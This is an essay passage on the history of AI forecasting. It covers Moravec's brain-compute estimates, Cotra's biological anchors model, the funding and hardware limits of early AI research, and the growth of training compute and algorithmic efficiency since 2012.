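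These cards reach their speeds by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, whereas Moravec was thinking of a general-purpose processor. An ordinary desktop processor still manages only something like a million MIPS. Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who also took part in the *Peer Commentary*, had suggested in 1998 that specialised hardware could reach human-level computing power sooner. He guessed that $6,000 of reprogrammable chips could match Deep Blue, and that human-level AI was therefore "merely" a matter of programming. Moravec answered that the advantage of special hardware might be fleeting, but in AI it has lasted.

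Memory has lagged much further behind. Moravec assigned one byte to each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes, and expected computers to keep their traditional ratio of about one byte of memory for each operation per second. Bostrom likewise concluded that forecasters could concentrate on speed. A home computer with an RTX 5090 can match Moravec's estimate of the brain's arithmetic speed, but the card has 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than the 100 terabytes he estimated.

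Grace ran the same check in 2015 and found that hardware equal to Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if he was right about the brain, and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She also questioned his $1,000 threshold. A machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth about $1 million, so somebody should have built such a machine more than a decade before its price fell to $1,000.

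For emulation, she assumed that computing prices would keep falling tenfold every four years, and calculated when the hardware would cost no more than a person paid $100 an hour. She got 2027, 2043 and 2055 for the three levels of detail. The first date looks a little early. Ten thousand RTX 5090s provide 10^18 FLOP/s and cost $20 million at list price, or about $760 an hour spread over three years, before electricity.

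### Training costs more than running

All these figures are for running a finished mind, and they leave out the decades an adult brain has spent learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain would perform about 10^23 operations in that time at Moravec's rate of 10^14 a second, or about 10^24 at Cotra's 10^15.

AI developers passed the lower total in 2020 with the language model GPT-3. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) put its training at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about three of Moravec's lifetimes. GPT-3 wrote fluent text but was far below human level. Developers rarely publish such totals, but outside analysts put the training of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5,000 lifetimes. If the largest training runs kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the rate reported in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026),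 those of mid-2026 used around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 20,000 lifetimes.

Moravec imagined training robots with factory computers that would run at 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers. One of these factory computers would have needed about 160 years to train Grok 4.

Running a finished model, on the other hand, now seems to take less computation than a brain does. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that a leading model uses perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word). At five tokens a second, faster than most people talk, that is 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of Moravec's figure. At this rate, leading models do some intellectual work better than experts, but they still can't do everything people do, and the abilities they lack may need more computation.

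These models also learn from much more material than people do. Cotra calculated that a person would take about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 10,000 lifetimes of practice. One explanation is that evolution gives babies a head start, perhaps including a rough grasp of faces, language and physics. Commenters on the *Two-year update* disagreed about how much this explains. One compared evolution to a model's training before it is adapted to a task. Another replied that the genome holds far too little information to specify many of the brain's connections, so nearly everything must come from experience. Estimates of the computing power needed differ enormously depending on whether training is compared to a lifetime or to evolution, and this choice became a central problem for Cotra's model.

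### Biological anchors

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, for instance by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. She expected it to need abilities similar to those of human-level AI, though the two aren't the same. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much. For the first estimate she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a guide to her model.

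| Anchor | Basis of comparison | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
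| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 creatures were alive at any time over 10^16 seconds, each with a tiny worm's nervous system running at 10^4 FLOP/s. The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, which she raised about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems already needed much more data than people. She gave this anchor little weight because, if it were right, a rich company could probably have built transformative AI already for $30 million to $1 billion, and none had.

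The neural network anchors, which carry most of the weight, take only the speed from the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her figure for the brain. Existing networks have a fairly steady ratio of calculation to parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and this gave her a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Bigger models need more training examples, by a rule that researchers had measured on smaller ones. The total is then:

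*training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples*

The "seconds per example" are the horizon in the table, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A next-word prediction can be scored at once, but a model that has to learn how to master new skills may have to work through a whole skill before anyone can score it. Cotra considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

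She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that after 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

The worst error in Cotra's model was its estimate of algorithmic progress, though critics mostly attacked the anchors. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study that found the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed slower progress than that, at 30% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, later data showed efficiency at the frontier growing by about 200% a year. With some smaller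 errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the model. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the measured one. When John Crox put the new numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, it gave a date of 2030.

The anchors mattered much less. Dropping all of them except the one based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two weakly supported numbers. Nostalgebraist was thinking mainly of Moore's law, but was right that the model depended on very few numbers.

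Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method, partly because he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, this had not happened by early 2026. But Yudkowsky looks right that the date should be earlier than Cotra's. He argued that this was so either way, because if the existing approach proved slow, a new one would probably come before 2050.

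In 2022 researchers found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Smaller models trained on more data would have given better results from the same compute. Oddly, this finding pushed transformative AI further away in Cotra's forecast. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so training a model of that size on more data raised her estimate of the compute required. A commenter on her *Two-year update* objected that learning to train models with less compute is hardly a reason to expect AI later.

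Cotra moved her own forecast earlier. In that 2022 update she put the 50% point at about 2040, largely because she now thought that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough. By February 2026, according to Wilbin's account of an interview with her, she expected AI to reach that level in the early 2030s. That January, on Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of AI beating the top human expert in every field. In August she judged that AI was reaching the year's milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

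### Limits without dates

Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms of Cotra's report but still found it useful, for the reason given in the title of his reply on Cold Takes, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this view, a comparison with the brain shows roughly how much computation could be enough, even if it can't show when somebody will manage to use it.

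Even the upper limit of 10^41 FLOP, which is based on repeating the whole computation by which evolution produced human intelligence, might not be enough. Lin pointed out in *Biological Anchors External Review* that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a computer could search efficiently.

Grace reasoned that if computing power equal to the brain's became cheap and nothing happened, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important. By Moravec's estimate, which is at the lower end, research projects have been able to afford that much computing power for well over a decade, and nobody has built human-level AI just by having enough of it. Someone who trusts the emulation figures can reply that the hardware still isn't adequate, but that is hard to reconcile with models that do expert work using far less computation than a brain.

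Moravec's defenders rightly point out that AI did become very capable in the decade he named. But training those systems took thousands of times more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime, on hardware worth billions of dollars. Nobody could have predicted when companies would start spending on that scale from a forecast of when hardware matching the brain would cost $1,000.

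## Whether lack of money and hardware explains AI's slow start

Moravec estimated that a human-level mind needs about 100 million MIPS. AI programs in the 1970s and 1980s ran at about 1 MIPS, so if his estimate is even roughly right, researchers then had no chance of building one. Moravec used this to explain the field's poor record. He wrote that AI had "marked time" for thirty of its fifty years, rather than making slow progress throughout. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about a hundred thousand times as powerful, but the power available to a single AI program barely changed.

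### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, because the US government hoped for things like automatic translation from Russian. The first results were unimpressive, but after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the government kept up moderate funding in case AI suddenly worked. Military support fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended. In the late 1970s the Stanford AI Lab got a 1.5-MIPS computer only because the manufacturer donated it. Each time funding shrank, researchers moved to a cheaper class of machine that had just become as fast as their old one. The table combines Moravec's paper with the prices in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a set of notes from his book.

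| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | That of a supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars, up to $10 million | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Later 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

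The prices are rough, and in 1976 Moravec himself put a new PDP-10 at about half a million dollars, but the pattern is clear enough. 1 MIPS became thousands of times cheaper, and AI researchers used nearly all of that gain to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By 1990 they had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so further gains went into speed, which reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec thought this increase in speed explained why machines had suddenly begun to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP, running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

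Moravec gave two different accounts of where the money went. In *Power and Presence* he wrote that the money available fell as fast as computing got cheaper. In *The big freeze* (1998), the caption to a chart in the same book, he added that the number of AI computers rose. The $10 million that bought one computer in the 1960s would have bought a thousand Sun-3s. A field that buys a thousand small computers for the price of one big one has spread its money over more people and may be no poorer than before.

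AI had more people by the late 1970s. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that membership of SIGART, the main American association for people interested in AI, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Popular histories describe those years as the field's first "winter". Membership doesn't measure budgets, and Haigh allows that the few elite laboratories may have suffered. Moravec and most other people who wrote memoirs had worked at those laboratories, so their accounts may not represent the whole field. The average researcher's share of computing probably went up even when the fastest program got no faster, because a PDP-10 served many users at once, while a Sun-3 served one.

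Chess was a major exception to the freeze. Computer companies lent their best machines because a winning program was free advertising, and some of the Control Data and Cray computers used were being tested before delivery to the nuclear weapons laboratories. Chess programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956, which is very weak, to over 2,700 in 1997, which is world-champion level. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could examine. He thought that researchers in oil exploration and intelligence gathering had also kept access to large computers, but most of their work was secret.

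### Whose computer sets the pace

The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec in the 1998 *Peer Commentary* whose computer was supposed to matter. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest computer any AI researcher had, Moravec needed to show how fast that computer was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers built from thousands of small processors, before 1990.

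Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford a supercomputer, and that even the few millions spent on the field over decades wouldn't have bought a serious one. That claim is hard to reconcile with the $10 million machines in his own history. He also blamed McCarthy, who had taught generations of students that they didn't need a supercomputer. Moravec had tried the Connection Machine during a 1992 sabbatical at the company that made it, where he adapted his robot-mapping program to a 4,096-processor model in half a dozen ways. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have cost less and been much less trouble.

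Moravec still estimated that Hanson's proposal, giving all the computers to 1% of the AI sites, would have multiplied those sites' computing power by 100 and put them seven years ahead. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that the remaining researchers would still be better funded, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers is ten times as much each. Moravec's seven years assumed that computing power doubled every year, as it did in the late 1990s. By his own figures, it doubled every two years during most of the freeze, so the hundredfold gain would have given a lead of about thirteen years.

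Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got computers capable of 100 trillion operations a second overnight. But under the circumstances of 1998, he wrote, computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Hanson also objected to the fields Moravec had chosen as evidence. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had all improved along with computers. But many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they could see that the problems needed a lot of computation. They worked instead in fields where they believed the limit was how much their programs knew. If they were right, progress in chess is no evidence of when programs will have common sense.

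Moravec thought the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of human thought. He argued that most of what makes people clever is unconscious, and requires trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he agreed, then, that faster hardware might not speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec never answered directly. He said that bigger systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet managed, and hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for them. Much later, programs did acquire this kind of knowledge by training on text with enormous amounts of computing power, so the two limits Hanson had separated, hardware and knowledge, turned out to be connected.

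### Moravec's budget model

Four days later Moravec sent Hanson a small model of his intuition. In the model, 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year, and each uses a workstation that costs another $100,000 a year with full support, so the field costs $200 million a year. A workstation does 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance takes 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Workstations must become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings, so full AI arrives in year 20.

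Moravec then modelled cutting staff and giving their computers to the remaining researchers. In his model, each doubling of a researcher's computing power brings the date forward by one year. But he reallocated only the money for computers, not the saved salaries. If the funder spends those salaries on computers as well, 500 researchers have $150 million a year for computing, or $300,000 each, which is three times the baseline instead of twice. The columns on the right extend his model to include the saved salaries.

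| Researchers | Computing power each | Full AI | Computing power each, with saved salaries | Full AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 1× | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 3× | Year 18.4 |
| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 15× | Year 16.1 |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 199× | Year 12.4 |

So the salaries are worth up to another year. (Moravec rounded 13.4 up to 14 in the last row.)

The remaining researchers still have to make all the discoveries. In the first row, the field puts in 20,000 researcher-years before it succeeds. In Moravec's last row, it puts in only 140, so each of the ten researchers would have to be about 140 times as productive as the people they replaced. Moravec didn't believe they could be. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that luck depends on having enough lottery tickets. Their AI would also cost $10 million a year to run, so most people would have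 to wait several more years for one they could afford.

Hanson called this the start of a model. It still needed a production function, which would give the number of successful experiments for any mix of people and computers. He pointed out that without diminishing returns to the number of people, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody in the exchange had the data to work out such a function. The model assumes that AI arrives when the hardware does, provided that the necessary discoveries have been made, so it can't be evidence that hardware held AI back.

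### What more money could have bought

David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody had put $20 million into a supercomputer for AI, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that it would take at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody in power expected it to pay off. He added that governments had spent on that scale once, in the 1960s, when they funded automatic translation and the management of nuclear war as national priorities, but the computers fell so far short of what was needed that the money couldn't make up the difference.

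In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay he first wrote in 1976, Moravec estimated that the PDP-10 was 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks like seeing. The largest scientific computers then on sale cost about $10 million and were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so even one of those would have been at least a thousand times too slow. Only a project on the scale of his multibillion-dollar plan to link a million microprocessors could have closed the gap. If his estimate was right, the price of computing held AI back, and smaller budget increases in the 1970s would have made little difference.

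In the same essay he complained that people in AI avoided acknowledging the problem because they thought nothing could be done about it and feared that admitting it would make AI look impractical and cost them their grants. He compared AI to flight, where a designer with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but even a roof shingle will fly with enough power.

John McCarthy read an early version of Moravec's paper and disagreed. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec was asking for a millionfold increase. McCarthy considered existing computers sufficient, but granted that the shortest path might well include that increase.

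McCarthy also argued that if Moravec really knew how to solve vision by brute force, he could demonstrate it slowly on one picture. By Moravec's estimate, a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point picture, and human vision applies about a thousand such operations to each image. One picture would therefore take 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

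It is a good test, because a slow computer can run any program that fits in its memory, given enough time. Moravec couldn't have passed it, since he didn't have the program. The best reply, already in his essay, is that researchers find out what works by trying competing schemes and comparing them. At two days per picture, a researcher can process fewer than 200 pictures a year. A computer too slow for this trial and error can keep researchers from finding a program it could run.

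Years later, in *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded part of McCarthy's position that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing. He wrote that this "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

### Why the money left

Sceptics argue the reverse, that funders stopped paying because AI had failed. Machine translation fits this account best. The US Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA had funded it for about a decade (Hutchins, 1996) when a committee called ALPAC published *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect" (quoted in *Science* by Nelson, 1967). American funding dried up afterwards.

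The British case is less clear. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for his opinion of AI, and he spent two months on it. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, though much less than people had expected. He was harshest about the work on robots that was supposed to join the two into a single science. British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. But according to Haigh, the council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, so the decision to cut funding probably did not follow from a neutral reading of the results. British AI was also short of hardware, even by the standards of the freeze. Edinburgh had been pressing for a PDP-10,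 the machine that most American researchers already had.

The largest change in American AI funding had little to do with results. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military use, because it worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over universities. Both sides therefore have a case. Translation lost its funding because it didn't work, but concerns about military influence also reduced funding for the big American laboratories.

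### When the money came back

AI had money in the 1980s and still did not do well, which counts against lack of money as the explanation for its slow start. Japan began its Fifth Generation project in 1982, to build computers for logical reasoning that people could address in ordinary language. American researchers used the threat of Japanese competition to get money from Washington, and Britain and Europe started their own programmes. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who joined the 1998 commentary, recalled that the Japanese had advertised their machines by the number of logical inferences they could make per second, "and not much came out of it". He thought speed was only one of several conditions necessary for intelligence. Moravec answered that most people in AI still underestimated how much scale matters. He wrote that nobody expects a mouse to think like a person, though a human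 brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, and that AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak.

DARPA (formerly ARPA) came even closer to testing Moravec's claim with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which began in 1983. The agency assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved, and it funded better hardware. According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, speech recognition went well but most of the rest disappointed. DARPA gave up on its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle, at the end of 1987, although the work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon helped in developing later self-driving cars.

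The Cyc project tested the belief that programs mainly lacked knowledge. Doug Lenat wanted to write down enough everyday facts for a program to learn the rest by reading, which he estimated would take about 2,000 years of human work. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, an industrial consortium, though these figures look more like totals for the whole consortium than for Cyc alone. Cyc now holds about 30 million rules, but it never became the program Lenat had in mind, possibly because nobody can write down everyday knowledge in one consistent form.

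These projects count against the idea that AI needed only money, but they are much weaker evidence about hardware. The supercomputers of 1990 did about a billion calculations a second, a hundred-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so he would have expected all the projects to fall short of human level. This also makes his explanation hard to test, because no failure before the 2000s could have counted against it.

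### Missing ideas

In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argued that the attempt to build general intelligence had made no progress in six decades. In his view, programs can't create new explanations as people can, and nobody understands how people do it. Faster computers won't help until philosophers or somebody else works that out, because programmers don't know what to program.

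Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", replied the same year in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He blamed weak hardware and very little funding for general intelligence, as opposed to programs for one narrow purpose. But he also blamed the difficulty of combining many components into a system that works only if they all work well together.

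Both explanations fit the record up to 2012. Moravec had inferred from the lack of progress that AI needed more powerful hardware, and Deutsch later inferred from it that AI needed a new idea. The only way to tell which was right was to supply the hardware without the idea.

Peter Voss, who coined the term AGI with Goertzel and Shane Legg in 2002, still blamed a lack of money in 2023, but not a lack of hardware. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) argues that no project has ever had both the right theory and enough funding. AI as a whole was well funded by then and had tens of thousands of researchers, but the paper holds that only a tiny number worked directly on general intelligence. Academics had to publish and companies had to produce impressive demonstrations, so nearly everybody ended up using their own ingenuity to solve particular problems instead of building a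 system that could solve problems itself. The success of ChatGPT suggested to Voss and Jovanović that hardware might no longer be a major bottleneck.

Voss has an interest in this argument because he runs a company that builds the kind of system he says deserves the money. The paper also calls it extremely unlikely that large language models would develop into general intelligence with relatively minor enhancements. These models have since done expert-level work without the theory he thought was missing, which makes it harder to argue that the money went to the wrong kind of research.

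### How much better hardware helped

In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg reported a weak link between hardware and AI performance, which is a problem for Moravec's argument. Their comparison of a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 with the modest growth in machine intelligence is especially hard to reconcile with it. But in *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg listed areas where hardware had clearly helped, including chess, text processing and computer vision.

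If Moravec is right that AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS until 1990, they missed the first twenty years of the billionfold growth in computing power between 1970 and 2010. Even if their computing power then doubled every year until 2010, it grew only about a millionfold, all of it after 1990. That is still a large increase, so limited hardware only partly explains AI's slow progress.

Grace later tried to measure how much hardware and software had each contributed to progress in six areas of computing. According to MIRI's summary, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, hardware accounted for about half of the progress in both game-playing programs and a set of physics simulations. For factoring large numbers, where computing power had grown 10,000-fold in twenty years, it was unclear how much of the improvement came from hardware.

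Half is far more than "weak", but each doubling of computing power may still add little. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, plotted chess ratings from the 1980s onwards and got nearly a straight line, although computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially. A player rated 100 points higher should win about 64% of the time, so a steady exponential increase in computing brought a steady but undramatic edge. A combinatorial explosion would have this effect. If each step offers ten choices, a computer a million times as fast can search only six steps further.

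Even in chess, Moravec's main example, powerful hardware turned out to be less necessary than it looked. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a modern version of the chess program Stockfish plays at Deep Blue's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. This fits McCarthy's view, since it means that a cheap machine could have matched the world champion three years before IBM's supercomputer did, if anybody had known how to program it. But nobody did, and Stockfish's developers found many of its improvements by having slightly different versions play millions of games against each other on modern computers.

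## What happened when the money and hardware arrived

After 2012, AI got the money and hardware that its early researchers had supposedly lacked. The years since then are the best test so far of the claim that low investment held the field back, but the test is flawed because researchers also developed new ideas in those years.

### How much money and how much hardware

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Astral Codex Ten gave a lower figure of 3.6-fold a year. The rate depends on which models people count.

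The cost of training has grown more slowly, at about 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold while cost grows 3.5-fold, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year as the year before. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in training compute, and cheaper computing for the rest. Moravec and Bostrom had based their forecasts on cheaper computing. If budgets had stayed at their 2020 level, cheaper computing alone would have increased the compute used in training runs less than tenfold in six years.

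Developers rarely publish what a run costs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Extrapolating from that figure at 3.5-fold growth a year puts the cost of a leading run three years later at more than $4 billion. Developers have also let their runs go on for longer, which accounts for about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

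Spending on hardware is easier to follow, because public companies have to report it. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for the third quarter of 2026. The total was more than $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day, up 84% on a year earlier. Moravec thought in 1998 that a serious attempt at human-level AI would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars, which these four companies now spend in a few hours. For the whole of 2026, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, a total of $720–740 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and offices, but Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, attributes most of it to chips and server sites.

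The companies no longer pay for all of this spending out of income. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which also counts Oracle, reports that the five firms' latest quarterly spending on property and equipment exceeded their operating cash flow by $31.8 billion.

The AI developers' own spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the capital spending total greatly overstates the amount spent on creating better models.

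### What ten times more compute buys

Companies spent this much partly because they could predict what they would get. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers measure how badly it does by its *loss*, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln(20), or about 3.

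Loss falls with training compute along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

*L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)*

*C* is the training compute, and *L₀* is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the method and the data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted the curve to small models of a modern design and got a floor of 1.9 and an exponent *b* of 0.093.

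If a model has a loss of 3.0, which is 1.1 above the floor, ten times as much compute multiplies that gap by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81. The gap shrinks to 0.89 and the loss to 2.79. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of about 20 equally likely options to about 16, and another tenfold increase in compute lowers it to about 14. Halving the original gap would take about 1,700 times the compute. Other researchers have measured steeper curves on different data. With the steepest exponent that Gundlach and colleagues quote, 0.154, halving the gap would take about 90 times the compute.

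Returns diminish sharply but predictably. A developer can fit a curve to the results of cheap training runs and estimate the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. DARPA could predict far less when it bet on better hardware in the 1980s.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) related compute to a more practical measure than loss, the *time horizon* used by the evaluation group METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because each family's developers had used the same methods and varied mainly the compute. Within a family, ten times the training compute was associated with a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

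That is a sizeable gain from hardware alone, but the evidence for it is thin. It covers only two model families, Whitfill and colleagues estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them, and the gains seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models.

### Compute or better algorithms

Time horizons have grown much faster than the growth in compute would explain. They doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3-fold a year, while a fivefold increase in compute should by itself give only about 2.1-fold. Something else has also improved, usually called algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of ability.

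The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected hundreds of published language models and fitted a statistical model relating each one's performance to its size, training data and date. If a later model did better than an earlier one with the same size and data, they credited the difference to algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. According to Gundlach and colleagues, this adds up to a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, while the compute developers used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 60% of the progress and algorithms for about 40%.

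The method wrongly assumes that every developer had equally good algorithms at any given time. The developers with the most compute probably tended to have the best algorithms too, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two statistically. Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the original estimate's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own best guess has risen to tenfold a year once he includes the training that follows the initial reading of text, but he would not be surprised by anything from twofold to fiftyfold.

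Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual savings implied a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. But a model with all the improvements at once was only 7.9 times as efficient, because the improvements overlapped. Even after including generous published estimates for better data and other untested factors, they reached only about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

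They found most of the missing factor by making the models bigger. When they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's lead grew with the amount of compute, from about 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. They extended the two curves to a typical large budget of 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and got:

| Change | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
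| Smaller models trained on more data | 3.7× |
| All the other improvements | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The first two changes save more compute as compute budgets grow, and they account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a log scale. With 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 would have given only about a 20-fold gain, compared with 32-fold from ten years of Moore's law.

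If this is right, much of what looked like a steady flow of inventions was a couple of inventions whose value rose as companies bought more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. Such a model needs about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at any size, so by that comparison there is no further progress after the first year. The same series of models seems to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, for as long as budgets keep growing, even if nobody invents anything.

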